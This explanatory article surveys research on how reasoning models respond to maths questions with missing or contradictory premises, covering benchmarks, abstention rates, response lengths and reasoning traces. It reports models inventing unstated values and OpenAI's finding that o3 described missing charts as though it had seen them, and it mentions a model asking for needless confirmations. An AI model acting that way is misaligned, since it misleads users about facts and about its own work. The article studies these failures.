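# How reasoning models handle questions with missing or contradictory premises

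## What is an ill-posed question, and what should a model do with one?

An ill-posed question is one whose premises do not determine exactly one answer, either because a needed fact is absent (a missing premise) or because the stated facts cannot all be true together (contradictory premises). For example, if James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, the question of how far he runs in a week has one answer, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. If the question left out the length of each sprint, nobody could work out the total. If it instead included an additional premise that James runs 400 metres a week in all, the premises would conflict.

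People sometimes ask language models ill-posed questions without meaning to. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model can't work out the weight by thinking harder, so it should ask for it or explain how to calculate the dose from it.

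The topic drew attention in 2025 because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, often answered questions with a missing premise anyway, and wrote far more on them than on sound questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the seven reasoning models still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

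### A few terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and researchers measure the length of its output in tokens. An instruction-tuned model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, has been trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. Developers often make a reasoning model by training an instruction-tuned model further. The best-known early reasoning models are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The text a reasoning model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace.

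The thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may use for that trace, or the effort setting that controls it. Kirichenko and colleagues set budgets for s1.1, an open reasoning model from 2025, by cutting off its trace after a fixed number of tokens, from 512 to 4,096, and forcing it to answer. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting instead, so outsiders can ask for more or less reasoning but cannot see exactly what the setting does.

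Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when its final answer passes an automatic check. For the James question, the check compares the answer with 540. Under the rule in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), a correct answer to an answerable question earns 1, while a wrong answer and an unjustified refusal both earn 0. A model trained this way therefore loses nothing by guessing. This is fairly harmless on sound questions, but only experiments can show whether the habit carries over to unsound ones.

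### When a premise is missing

Fan and colleagues give a formal definition. Let Q be a question and P a set of premises P₁, …, Pₙ. Then write

F(P, Q) = { A : P entails A, and A is an answer that resolves Q }

for the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Now take one premise Pᵢ away and call what remains P′. By their definition, the altered question (P′, Q) lacks a premise exactly when

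|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. In words: the full premises lead to exactly one answer, and without Pᵢ they no longer do.

James's question has three premises (3 sprints per session, 3 sessions a week, 60 metres per sprint), and F contains only the number 540. If we remove the 60 metres and call the unknown sprint length d, the weekly total becomes 9d. F is now empty, because it contains only answers that the premises entail. Many totals are possible, such as 540 if d is 60 or 900 if d is 100, but the premises don't entail any one of them. Removing an irrelevant premise, such as the colour of James's shoes, would leave F unchanged and the question sound.

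The definition does not specify what counts as "resolving" a question. The two remaining premises entail that the total is 9d, so if a formula is an acceptable answer, F has one member again and the question passes as sound. Since the question was how many metres James runs, requiring a number seems the better reading, but researchers have not agreed on this. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) treats a formula with variables as a sign that the model has recognised the flaw. Fan and colleagues instruct their automatic grader to treat such a formula as an ordinary answer in two of their four test sets.

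Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use a different formalism, which has the advantage of pointing to the fact that is missing. They treat a question as a set of variables, constraints that link the variables, known values for some of them, and a target to solve for. A question is underspecified when the constraints and the known values together do not settle the target. For James the constraint is

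total = sprints × sessions × d,

with sprints = 3 and sessions = 3. The smallest set of variables whose values would settle the total is {d}, so one well-chosen question to the user is enough. Had the number of sessions gone missing too, it would take two.

Li and colleagues also separate underspecification from ambiguity. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer. Suppose it were unclear whether James's 60 metres covers the way out only or the way out and back. One reading gives 540 metres and the other 1,080, and both include every fact needed for an answer. The distinction is clear in theory, but not every test set follows it. Sun and colleagues label about half of their unanswerable questions "ambiguous key information", but in their example of that class, Jack received "some" emails in the morning, which would ordinarily count as a missing number.

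### When the premises conflict

If the question includes the 60 metres again but also says that James runs 400 metres a week in all, multiplication gives 540 metres and the new sentence gives 400. The definition by Fan and colleagues does not cover this case, because it describes removing a premise and here one has been added. But the underlying test, whether exactly one answer follows from the premises, still works.

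In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so F contains every number. Here the premises make James's weekly total both 540 and 400 metres, so 540 = 400. Subtracting 400 from both sides and dividing by 140 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives n = 0, which makes all numbers equal, so the total is also 7 metres and a million metres. Consistent premises can never entail two different totals, so with them F holds one number, or none if a necessary premise is missing.

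Nobody who meets the question in real life concludes that James runs 7 metres a week. People see that two numbers clash. But the difference between an empty F and an overfull one still matters in practice. The user can fix a missing premise by supplying it, but has to fix a contradiction by withdrawing a premise, and the answer depends on which one. If the 400 was a mistake, James runs 540 metres. If the 60 or one of the threes was a mistake, he runs 400.

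The two flaws also differ in how easily a solver can miss them. Anyone who tries to multiply 3 × 3 × d notices that d has no value. But a solver given 3, 3 and 60 can calculate 540 without using the sentence about the 400 metres, and so may not notice the contradiction. A model that handles one flaw well may therefore not handle the other well.

Some related kinds of question have neither missing nor contradictory premises. Kirichenko and colleagues classify separately the questions that assume something false about the world, which conflict with the facts rather than with another premise. They also have a separate class for questions to which nobody knows the answer, where more detail from the user would not help.

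### Good and bad replies

Suppose the question about James leaves out the 60-metre sprint length. A model can point out that the total can't be worked out without it, ask how long each sprint is, or answer conditionally that the total is nine times the length of a sprint. Each of these replies leaves the user better informed. A bad reply would make up a sprint length of 100 metres, treat it as part of the question, and answer that James runs 900 metres a week. If the question is contradictory instead, the model can point out that 540 and 400 conflict, ask which figure is right, or give 540 based on the sprint figures and 400 based on the stated total.

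*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to missing-premise questions into five classes: asking for the premise, answering conditionally, abstaining, making an explicit assumption, and "silent hallucination", as in the answer of 900 metres above. It ranks asking and answering conditionally above a generic refusal, and it penalises definite answers that lack support. That ranking seems right, because a bare "this cannot be answered" is true but leaves the user to find out why.

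Answers that state their assumptions are harder to classify. Fan and colleagues print two replies to a question that gives the price Kyle paid for last year's best-selling book, $19.50, and asks for the original price without giving the discount. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and invited the user to supply it. DeepSeek-R1 called a 25% discount a common assumption in such cases, divided 19.50 by 0.75 and gave the original price as $26. A careful reader can see where the 25% came from, but the reply presented that figure as customary and gave the final price without a condition. That makes it closer to inventing a value than to giving a conditional answer.

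Every word problem needs unstated assumptions, such as that James finishes his sprints and keeps to his schedule, and a model that asked about them would be tiresome to use. The line between a harmless default and an invented fact is therefore partly a matter of convention. The makers of test sets mostly avoid unclear cases by removing quantities that no convention supplies. Fan and colleagues also had people check the altered questions and discard any that could still be solved.

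Researchers call a final response an abstention if it withholds a definite answer, whether it names the flaw, asks for the missing fact or states that the question has no answer. The abstention rate, which some papers call abstention recall, is the share of ill-posed questions on which a model abstains. Definitions vary in borderline cases, as the earlier "9d" example suggests.

### How researchers make ill-posed questions

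Collecting ill-posed questions from real users is awkward because someone has to establish what is wrong with each one, so most researchers take well-posed questions and alter them to make them ill-posed. A common source is GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems that includes the problem about James.

The most common method is to delete a condition, but the amount deleted varies considerably. Fan and colleagues made MiP-GSM8K ("MiP" for missing premise) by taking problems with two or three numerical conditions and deleting one at random. Kirichenko and colleagues made GSM8K-Abstain by deleting everything before the final question. This reduces the James problem to asking how many metres "he" runs in a week, which should be much easier to recognise as incomplete. Rates on the two sets are therefore not comparable, although both come from GSM8K and count as tests of missing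 premises.

Another way to make an ill-posed question is to swap questions between problems. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the text is about Paco and his sweet and salty cookies, but the question is how many pencils "she" has. They call such problems logically inconsistent. In the terms used here, they are missing-premise questions, because the information about Paco's cookies is irrelevant to the number of pencils and doesn't conflict with any answer. The simplest way is to leave a variable undefined, as in a request for the value of ln(a + b).

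A question writer can create contradictory premises by adding a sentence that conflicts with the others, like James's 400 metres, or by changing a value until the conditions become impossible. Sun and colleagues have a class of "unrealistic conditions" for cases such as fitting triangles of zero height and zero width into a square. Their labels are imprecise in places. For example, they class a problem about a baker who made 13 cakes and sold 91 of them as missing its question, because it breaks off after "How many?", but its numbers are also contradictory.

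Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection unanswerable. They gave it five kinds of flaw, adapted from Sun and colleagues, and let it choose the kind that suited each problem or leave the problem unchanged. Two of the researchers then checked 300 samples. About 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were properly unanswerable, against 67% for GPT-4o, which often produced questions that still had an answer or were broken in some trivial way. The two checkers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a competition mathematics problem has a solution.

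The sets that matter most for the experiments are these:

| Test set | What it consists of | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| MiP-Formula | 50 formulas built by rule | A variable has no value |
| MiP-SVAMP | 300 elementary word problems | The question belongs to another problem |
| MiP-GSM8K | 582 grade-school word problems, each with its sound original | One numerical condition is gone |
| MiP-MATH | 58 competition problems, each with its sound original | One necessary premise is gone |
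| GSM8K-Abstain | GSM8K problems in a sound and a damaged version | Everything before the final question is gone |
| UMWP | 5,200 word problems, half of them sound | Five kinds, mostly missing or vague quantities |
| SUM | Competition problems rewritten by o3-mini; 246 checked ones for testing | The same five kinds |
| GSM-Q (part of QuestBench) | Grade-school word problems, 288 of them in the published results | One needed value is gone |

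Unlike the other sets, GSM-Q requires the model to pick the right clarifying question from a list, which includes "no questions needed", rather than solve the problem or object to it. The list is a hint that something may be missing, so a good score does not guarantee that a model would ask without being prompted. None of the eight sets consists of contradictions alone.

### Tests before 2025

The earlier tests covered models that newer ones have long since replaced, but the later test sets descend from them. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and observed that systems at the time tended to guess. Sun and colleagues modelled their five kinds of flaw on it in March 2024. They tested 31 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored highest, with an F1 of 85% (F1 combines the share of flawed questions that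 a model flags with the share of flagged questions that are actually flawed). Larger LLaMA models did better than smaller ones, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2, which were trained on human feedback, did better than the base versions.

Models did much worse on FaultyMath, from October 2024. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn 2,000 valid competition problems into faulty ones. GPT-4 then tried to solve each altered problem, read an explanation of the fault, and judged whether the problem was faulty and whether it had missed the fault the first time. They kept only the 635 problems that GPT-4 classed as faulty and missed, and human annotators confirmed 363 of them. Mathematical contradictions were among the most common faults. Of ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, catching 33% of the faults without a hint. GPT-4 caught 31% and Llama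 3 70B caught 7%. Skill at solving valid problems was a poor predictor of skill at catching faults. Llama 3 70B solved more valid problems than Qwen 1.5 72B, but Qwen caught four times as many faults.

These rates are low partly because the filter removed every fault that GPT-4 had found easy, so they don't measure how often 2024 models missed faults in general.

In one of the printed examples, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and so do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. The question asks for the cost of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. GPT-4 Turbo answered $5,825, which follows from the two equations but requires feathers to cost minus $233 a pound. The equations are consistent with each other but contradict the unstated premise that prices are positive, so a model can do the algebra correctly and still miss the problem.

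Rahman and colleagues also tried hints. When they told the models that a problem might be faulty, the share of faulty problems caught rose from 33% to 96% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 7% to 79% for Llama 3 70B. They note that some of that rise may be agreement with the prompt. When falsely told that a problem was valid, Gemini 1.5 Pro still caught 34% and Llama 3 70B caught 14%, both more than with no hint. These results hardly support their conclusion that false hints easily mislead models.

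None of the ten was a reasoning model in the later sense. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed this line of work in 2025 and judged that it did not establish how models trained to reason would handle unanswerable mathematics.

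## What do reasoning models do when a premise is missing?

When a premise was missing, the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 mostly answered anyway, after writing far more than they did on sound questions. The main evidence is an experiment published in April 2025 by Fan and colleagues, who gave twelve models the four MiP sets listed above. Only MiP-GSM8K and MiP-MATH include the sound originals, so only they show how removing a premise changes a model's behaviour.

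Five of the models were instruction-tuned and date from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma-2-27B, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other seven were reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini date from 2024. The other five date from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, s1.1-32B, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses.

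Fan and colleagues measured each model's average response length (the trace plus the final answer), its abstention rate on altered questions, and its accuracy on sound ones. GPT-4o graded the responses. Token counts came from each open model's own tokenizer or, for closed models, from the developer's API, so a token is not quite the same unit across models. Comparing the same model's response lengths on altered and sound questions avoids that problem.

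| Model | Kind | Tokens, sound GSM8K | Tokens, MiP-GSM8K | Abstention, MiP-GSM8K | Abstention, MiP-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Instruction-tuned | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Instruction-tuned | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction-tuned | 216 | 210 | 47.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 15.4% |
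| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 449 | 762 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 1,679 | 5,024 | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 4,780 | 10.1% | 1.9% |

The length given here for s1.1 on sound GSM8K questions, 1,679 tokens, comes from a bar chart in the paper and differs from the published table. The table lists identical lengths for s1.1 and QwQ on sound questions (1,896 tokens for GSM8K and 5,037 for MATH), while the chart matches it only for QwQ on GSM8K. Two different models are unlikely to have exactly the same lengths on both sets, so somebody probably copied QwQ's row into s1.1's. No corrected figure is available for s1.1 on the sound MATH problems.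 The chart and the table also disagree about R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's abstention rate on MiP-GSM8K (33.7% against 24.6%), but both figures are lower than the rate for any instruction-tuned model.

The MiP-MATH column also calls for caution. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/52, although the set has 58 problems. For example, o1's 30.8% is 16 out of 52. Each problem is therefore worth almost two percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little.

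### Longer responses

All seven reasoning models wrote more on MiP-GSM8K than on the complete original questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, or 2.6 times as many. Fan and colleagues say the responses are usually two to four times as long, a fair rounding of the range from 1.7 (o1-mini) to 4.4 (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B). All five instruction-tuned models wrote slightly less, as expected when a question requires less arithmetic.

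These averages combine the questions a model answered with those on which it abstained. Most of R1's extra tokens must come from questions it answered. If it had used only its usual 1,226 tokens on those, it would have had to average about 13,500 on the 16.5% of questions on which it abstained. For o1, which abstained on more than half of the questions, the averages don't show whether the extra tokens came mostly from questions it answered or from those on which it abstained.

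A model can also write at length and then abstain. MiP-SVAMP has the most obvious flaw of the four sets (the text is about cookies and the question is about pencils). On this set, o1 abstained on 99% of questions and GPT-4o on 96%, but o1 used 581 tokens per question and GPT-4o used 122. R1 abstained on 84% and used 1,996 tokens per question. The extra length here wastes time and money but doesn't indicate a wrong answer.

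The formulas produced the most extreme response lengths. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 12,911 tokens on average about formulas such as ln(a + b) in which a and b were undefined. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family, wrote 285. They abstained at almost the same rate, 42% and 44% respectively, so the roughly 12,600 additional tokens made no visible difference to the abstention rate.

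### Lower abstention, with exceptions

Fan and colleagues also conclude that models without special training for reasoning are much better at recognising a missing premise. The averages on MiP-GSM8K support this conclusion, as the five instruction-tuned models abstained on 49% of the questions and the seven reasoning models on 27%. Weak arithmetic can't explain the difference, because every model scored between 89% and 97% on the original questions, which had no missing premises. QwQ had the highest accuracy on those questions but the lowest abstention rate when a premise was missing.

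But o1 doesn't fit the conclusion. It abstained more often than GPT-4o, its instruction-tuned counterpart from OpenAI, on all four sets. On MiP-GSM8K, o1 abstained on 324 of 582 questions (55.7%) and GPT-4o on 273 (46.9%), a gap too large to be chance. The o1 rate was the highest of all twelve models, narrowly ahead of Gemini 1.5. On MiP-MATH the counts were 16 and 8, which is weaker evidence.

OpenAI's two smaller reasoning models had mixed results. o1-mini abstained more often than GPT-4o on two sets and less often on the other two, and o3-mini did so only on the formulas (76% against 70%). The four reasoning models from outside OpenAI did worst. On MiP-GSM8K and MiP-SVAMP, every one of them abstained less often than every instruction-tuned model. On the formulas, R1 abstained 6% of the time and QwQ never did. However, the grader counted a reply that left the variables in place as an answer,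 so some of those replies may have been harmless.

The finding about length therefore holds for all seven reasoning models, while the one about abstention holds for most of them and describes R1, QwQ and s1.1 much better than o1. Fan and colleagues call o1's ability to abstain promising, but they don't make an exception for o1 in their summary claim.

The instruction-tuned models did not do very well either. GPT-4o gave a definite answer to over half of the MiP-GSM8K questions, and on MiP-MATH ten of the twelve models abstained on a quarter of the questions or fewer. Gemma-2-27B had the highest abstention rate on MiP-MATH, at 38.5%, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the original questions, which had no missing premise, so its score partly reflects a general tendency to abstain on competition problems. Models otherwise rarely abstained on complete questions, and none did so on more than 1.4%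 of those from GSM8K.

One of the MATH problems shows why the missing premise is so hard to spot. A school has 360 students, of whom 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry, and 15 take none of them. 180 take calculus, and twice as many take chemistry as physics. 75 take both calculus and chemistry, 75 take both physics and chemistry, and 30 take both physics and calculus. The question is how many take physics. Writing p for that number and counting the 345 students who take at least one subject gives

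345 = 180 + p + 2p − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15,

so 3p = 330 and p = 110. Now suppose that the number taking calculus were missing. With c in its place the equation becomes c + 3p = 510, which has many solutions. A solver would have to set up the equation to find this out, since the text still contains plenty of numbers and nothing about it looks incomplete. A question about Paco's pencils needs no algebra at all.

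The results on MiP-MATH therefore depend on whether a model can do enough of the mathematics to find the gap and whether it then reports it. The instruction-tuned models may have scored low mainly because they couldn't do enough of the mathematics. R1 and QwQ should be better at the mathematics, but R1 abstained on only two problems and QwQ on only one.

### What the extra text consists of

OpenAI does not publish the raw traces of its reasoning models, but the traces of the four open models are available. Fan and colleagues counted certain words and the steps in the responses to GSM8K questions. They define a step as a block of text separated from others by a blank line. The table gives the average counts per response, first for sound questions and then for altered ones. The count for "maybe" includes "perhaps" and "might".

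| Model | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "Maybe" | "Check" | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 → 14.4 | 1.7 → 16.9 | 4.3 → 44.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 21.2 → 54.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.4 → 19.7 | 0.1 → 11.5 | 0.4 → 38.4 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 12.7 → 54.9 |
| s1.1-32B | 6.0 → 21.9 | 4.0 → 42.0 | 7.8 → 84.8 | 3.0 → 5.5 | 29.0 → 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.4 → 19.4 | 6.7 → 47.0 | 12.4 → 94.1 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 39.2 → 97.9 |

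GPT-4o's counts for these words were zero on both kinds of question, and its steps fell from 6.2 to 4.7.

R1's responses became 2.6 times as long, while "wait" appeared 4 times as often per response, and "alternatively" and the "maybe" group about 10 times as often. "Check" appeared only 1.5 times as often, so it became rarer per thousand tokens, as it did in QwQ and s1.1. R1's steps stayed at about 60 tokens each, so the additional length came from more steps. Judging by the vocabulary, most of the added steps proposed another possibility, and few verified anything.

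Fan and colleagues tried to measure repetition more directly for s1.1. They turned each step into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, that represents its meaning, and compared every pair of steps in a response by their cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b this is

a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.50 for altered questions and 0.45 for sound ones. The variance was about a tenth as large for altered questions, so the steps resembled each other to much the same degree throughout the response. The researchers read this as considerable redundancy, with the model going back over the same reasoning with minor changes.

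A difference of 0.05 is rather weak support for that. The comparison used only responses with more than 50 steps, and s1.1 averaged 29 steps on sound questions, so the responses to sound questions in the comparison were unusually long. If there were few of them, their averages would be noisier, which would also raise the variance. An altered question also has fewer facts to write about, so the steps in a response to it would be somewhat similar even if each contained a new idea.

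The printed examples are better evidence. In the trace behind R1's answer of $26 for Kyle's book, described earlier, R1 considers whether the problem assumes a standard discount, involves sales tax, follows an earlier question that might have given the discount, is a trick question, or comes from another language or country. After almost every idea, it notes again that the text gives no discount or tax rate. Fan and colleagues omit 24 further paragraphs from the printed trace, and at the end R1 settles on a 25% discount that it had already mentioned near the beginning.

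s1.1's response to a request for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, with neither symbol defined, wanders further. One early suggestion is that γ stands for the five letters of the word "gamma" and Ξ for its place in the Greek alphabet, fourteenth, which makes 19. Alphabet positions alone give 3 + 14 = 17, and Greek numerals give 3 + 60 = 63. There are also excursions into surface tension and the programming language APL. After more than 70 paragraphs the final answer is 63. Gemini 1.5 received the same question and replied in a few lines that the expression had no value without definitions of its symbols.

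So the model mostly repeats the same steps, not the same words. It guesses, finds that nothing in the question supports the guess, and guesses again. On a sound question, this loop usually ends when a guess fits the stated facts. When a premise is missing, the model can't confirm any guess, so it has to either abstain or choose one arbitrarily. In the traces, the model also frequently doubts whether the question has an answer, which a later section examines.

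### Traces that never reach an answer

The loop may also never end. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, counted this as a separate outcome. They tested five small open models: three that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from later that spring (the numbers are billions of parameters). They capped each response at 10,000 tokens. In the prompt, they instructed the model to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if the problem lacked information. Fan and colleagues asked their questions without a system prompt, so the two studies' abstention rates are not directly comparable.

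Liu and colleagues sorted responses to unanswerable questions into three classes. In a correct abstention, the model finishes its trace and says that it doesn't know or explains why the question has no answer. In a hallucinated answer, it finishes its trace and gives a definite result. In what they call cognitive fixation, it reaches the token limit without answering or abstaining.

One of their questions asks for the value of

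[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)],

and says only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. If ⊗ meant addition the result would be 0, and if it meant subtraction it would be −6. One printed response observes that nobody has defined the operation and ends with "I don't know". Another begins almost identically, but then keeps restarting from the same sentence of the problem, wondering first whether the information is insufficient and then whether the operation might be associative, and never finishes. Their example of a hallucinated answer concerns the savings from buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model included a shipping and handling charge of $9.99, which the question had not mentioned, and gave 6 as the answer.

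The shares depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. The table covers the 284 unanswerable competition problems in the SUM test set, which Liu and colleagues used, and 300 easier word problems from UMWP. In both sets, some problems have flaws other than missing premises.

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: hallucinated | SUM: unfinished | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: hallucinated | UMWP: unfinished |
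|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 30.7% | 53.3% | 16.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 0.3% |

On the competition problems, 60% or more of each model's failures were unfinished traces. On the easier problems, most failures were made-up answers, and for the three best models almost all were. An unfinished trace wastes the user's time and money but is obviously a failure, whereas a made-up answer looks like any other answer.

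However, the unfinished traces were not necessarily stuck, and some might have ended in an abstention or an answer at 15,000 tokens. Competition problems take a lot of working even when they are sound, and these models solved only 61% to 70% of the answerable SUM problems under the same limit. Fan and colleagues report average lengths on MiP-MATH of 9,876 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 10,242 for QwQ, so a limit of 10,000 would have cut off many responses that were completed.

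When the models did abstain, they usually explained why correctly. Liu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compare each explanation with a reference explanation by GPT-4o. For each of the five models, the number of SUM questions with a correct explanation was 85% to 92% of the number it abstained on. This suggests that most abstentions were not just lucky uses of a phrase suggested in the prompt.

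The Qwen3 models abstained far more often than the distilled ones. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B did better than the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on both sets. On the easier UMWP problems, Qwen3-14B used 1,279 tokens on the unanswerable questions and 877 on the answerable ones, an increase of just under half. The increases for Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were about as large, but the two smaller distilled models used roughly three times as many tokens on the unanswerable questions.

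The published lengths for SUM are less reliable. If 55.3% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces ran to 10,000 tokens, its average must be at least 5,530, but the paper reports 5,088. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same problem. Perhaps the averages leave out some unfinished traces or count them differently. Either way, the reported averages can't establish that the gap in length disappeared for Qwen3-14B on hard problems, even though they are nearly equal (3,713 tokens on unanswerable problems and 3,768 on answerable ones).

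### Missing images

Outside mathematics, the missing premise can be a whole document or picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, describes a simple test of this kind. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and asked models the questions anyway. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done, for instance by describing a chart as though the model had looked at it.

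o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, gave deceptive responses 87% of the time. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, the figure was 9%. The result for o3 is striking because the flaw is so obvious. Finding the gap in a competition problem may take several lines of algebra, but here the model only has to notice that there is no picture.

The improvement came after OpenAI trained the model on the same kind of failure. It removed important content, including images, from user requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. It similarly trained the model with web-browsing tools that were switched off or returned errors. In the corresponding test, deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

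Progress was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. There, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, because a response can fail to abstain without being deceptive. Still, it seems that a model can learn to report a missing attachment without becoming equally good at noticing a missing fact. We can't tell from the table of results whether o3's tendency to invent charts was related to reasoning, because the table doesn't include an instruction-tuned model.

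For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI used prompts representative of real conversations to test for the kinds of deception discussed in the GPT-5 card. It also added a category called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. This is close to the opposite fault, since the model asks the user even though it has what it needs.

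## What do they do when the premises contradict each other?

Models often answer contradictory questions too, usually without mentioning the conflict. But relative to instruction-tuned models, reasoning models do better on these questions than on ones with missing premises. In one 2025 test the two groups did equally well on average, and in two tests published in 2026 most of the reasoning models did clearly better.

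### How a solver can miss a contradiction

A model can work out James's 540 metres (3 × 3 × 60) without using the sentence that gives his weekly total as 400. It will find the conflict only if it compares the two figures.

The position of the conflict should therefore matter. If the extra sentence instead said that each sprint was 50 metres, the model would have two values for the same quantity and would have to choose one before multiplying. Other conflicts appear only in the answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. He has $2,000 after the rent and $500 after the donation, so he can't give her $700. A model that finishes the arithmetic gets minus $200, which is hard to overlook, but the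 paper prints a reply in which a model without reasoning training simply reports that Zaid has minus $200 left.

### Contradictions in word problems

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different group from QuestBench's) tested direct and indirect conflicts separately. Its benchmark, PCBench, has 1,200 flawed problems, made with GPT-4.1 from grade-school, Chinese college-entrance and olympiad problems. In a quarter of them, an inserted premise directly contradicts another premise, as in the 50 metres example. In another quarter, the inserted premise contradicts only what several premises imply together, as in the 400 example. The other half have a different kind of flaw, a mistake in a worked solution, but the overall rates cover all 1,200 problems.

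A response succeeds if it contains a valid explanation of the flaw, even if it then gives a definite answer. In one problem, a school has both twice and three times as many boys as girls. DeepSeek-V3 noted the contradiction, used the second ratio, and answered that the school has 48 teachers. This counted as a success, so these rates reflect a more lenient standard than abstention rates do.

The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows how often each one named the flaw, first without a hint and then when the prompt told it to check the premises. The token counts are averages for the easy problems.

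| Model | Kind | Named the flaw, no hint | Named the flaw, told to check | Tokens, sound | Tokens, flawed, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Instruction-tuned | 27.2% | 53.5% | 217 | 304 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning off | 24.8% | 61.8% | 249 | 337 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% | 255 | 347 |
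| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 20.6% | 59.9% | 257 | 339 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning on | 32.4% | 60.5% | 1,310 | 3,039 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 26.8% | 57.2% | 1,573 | 3,735 |
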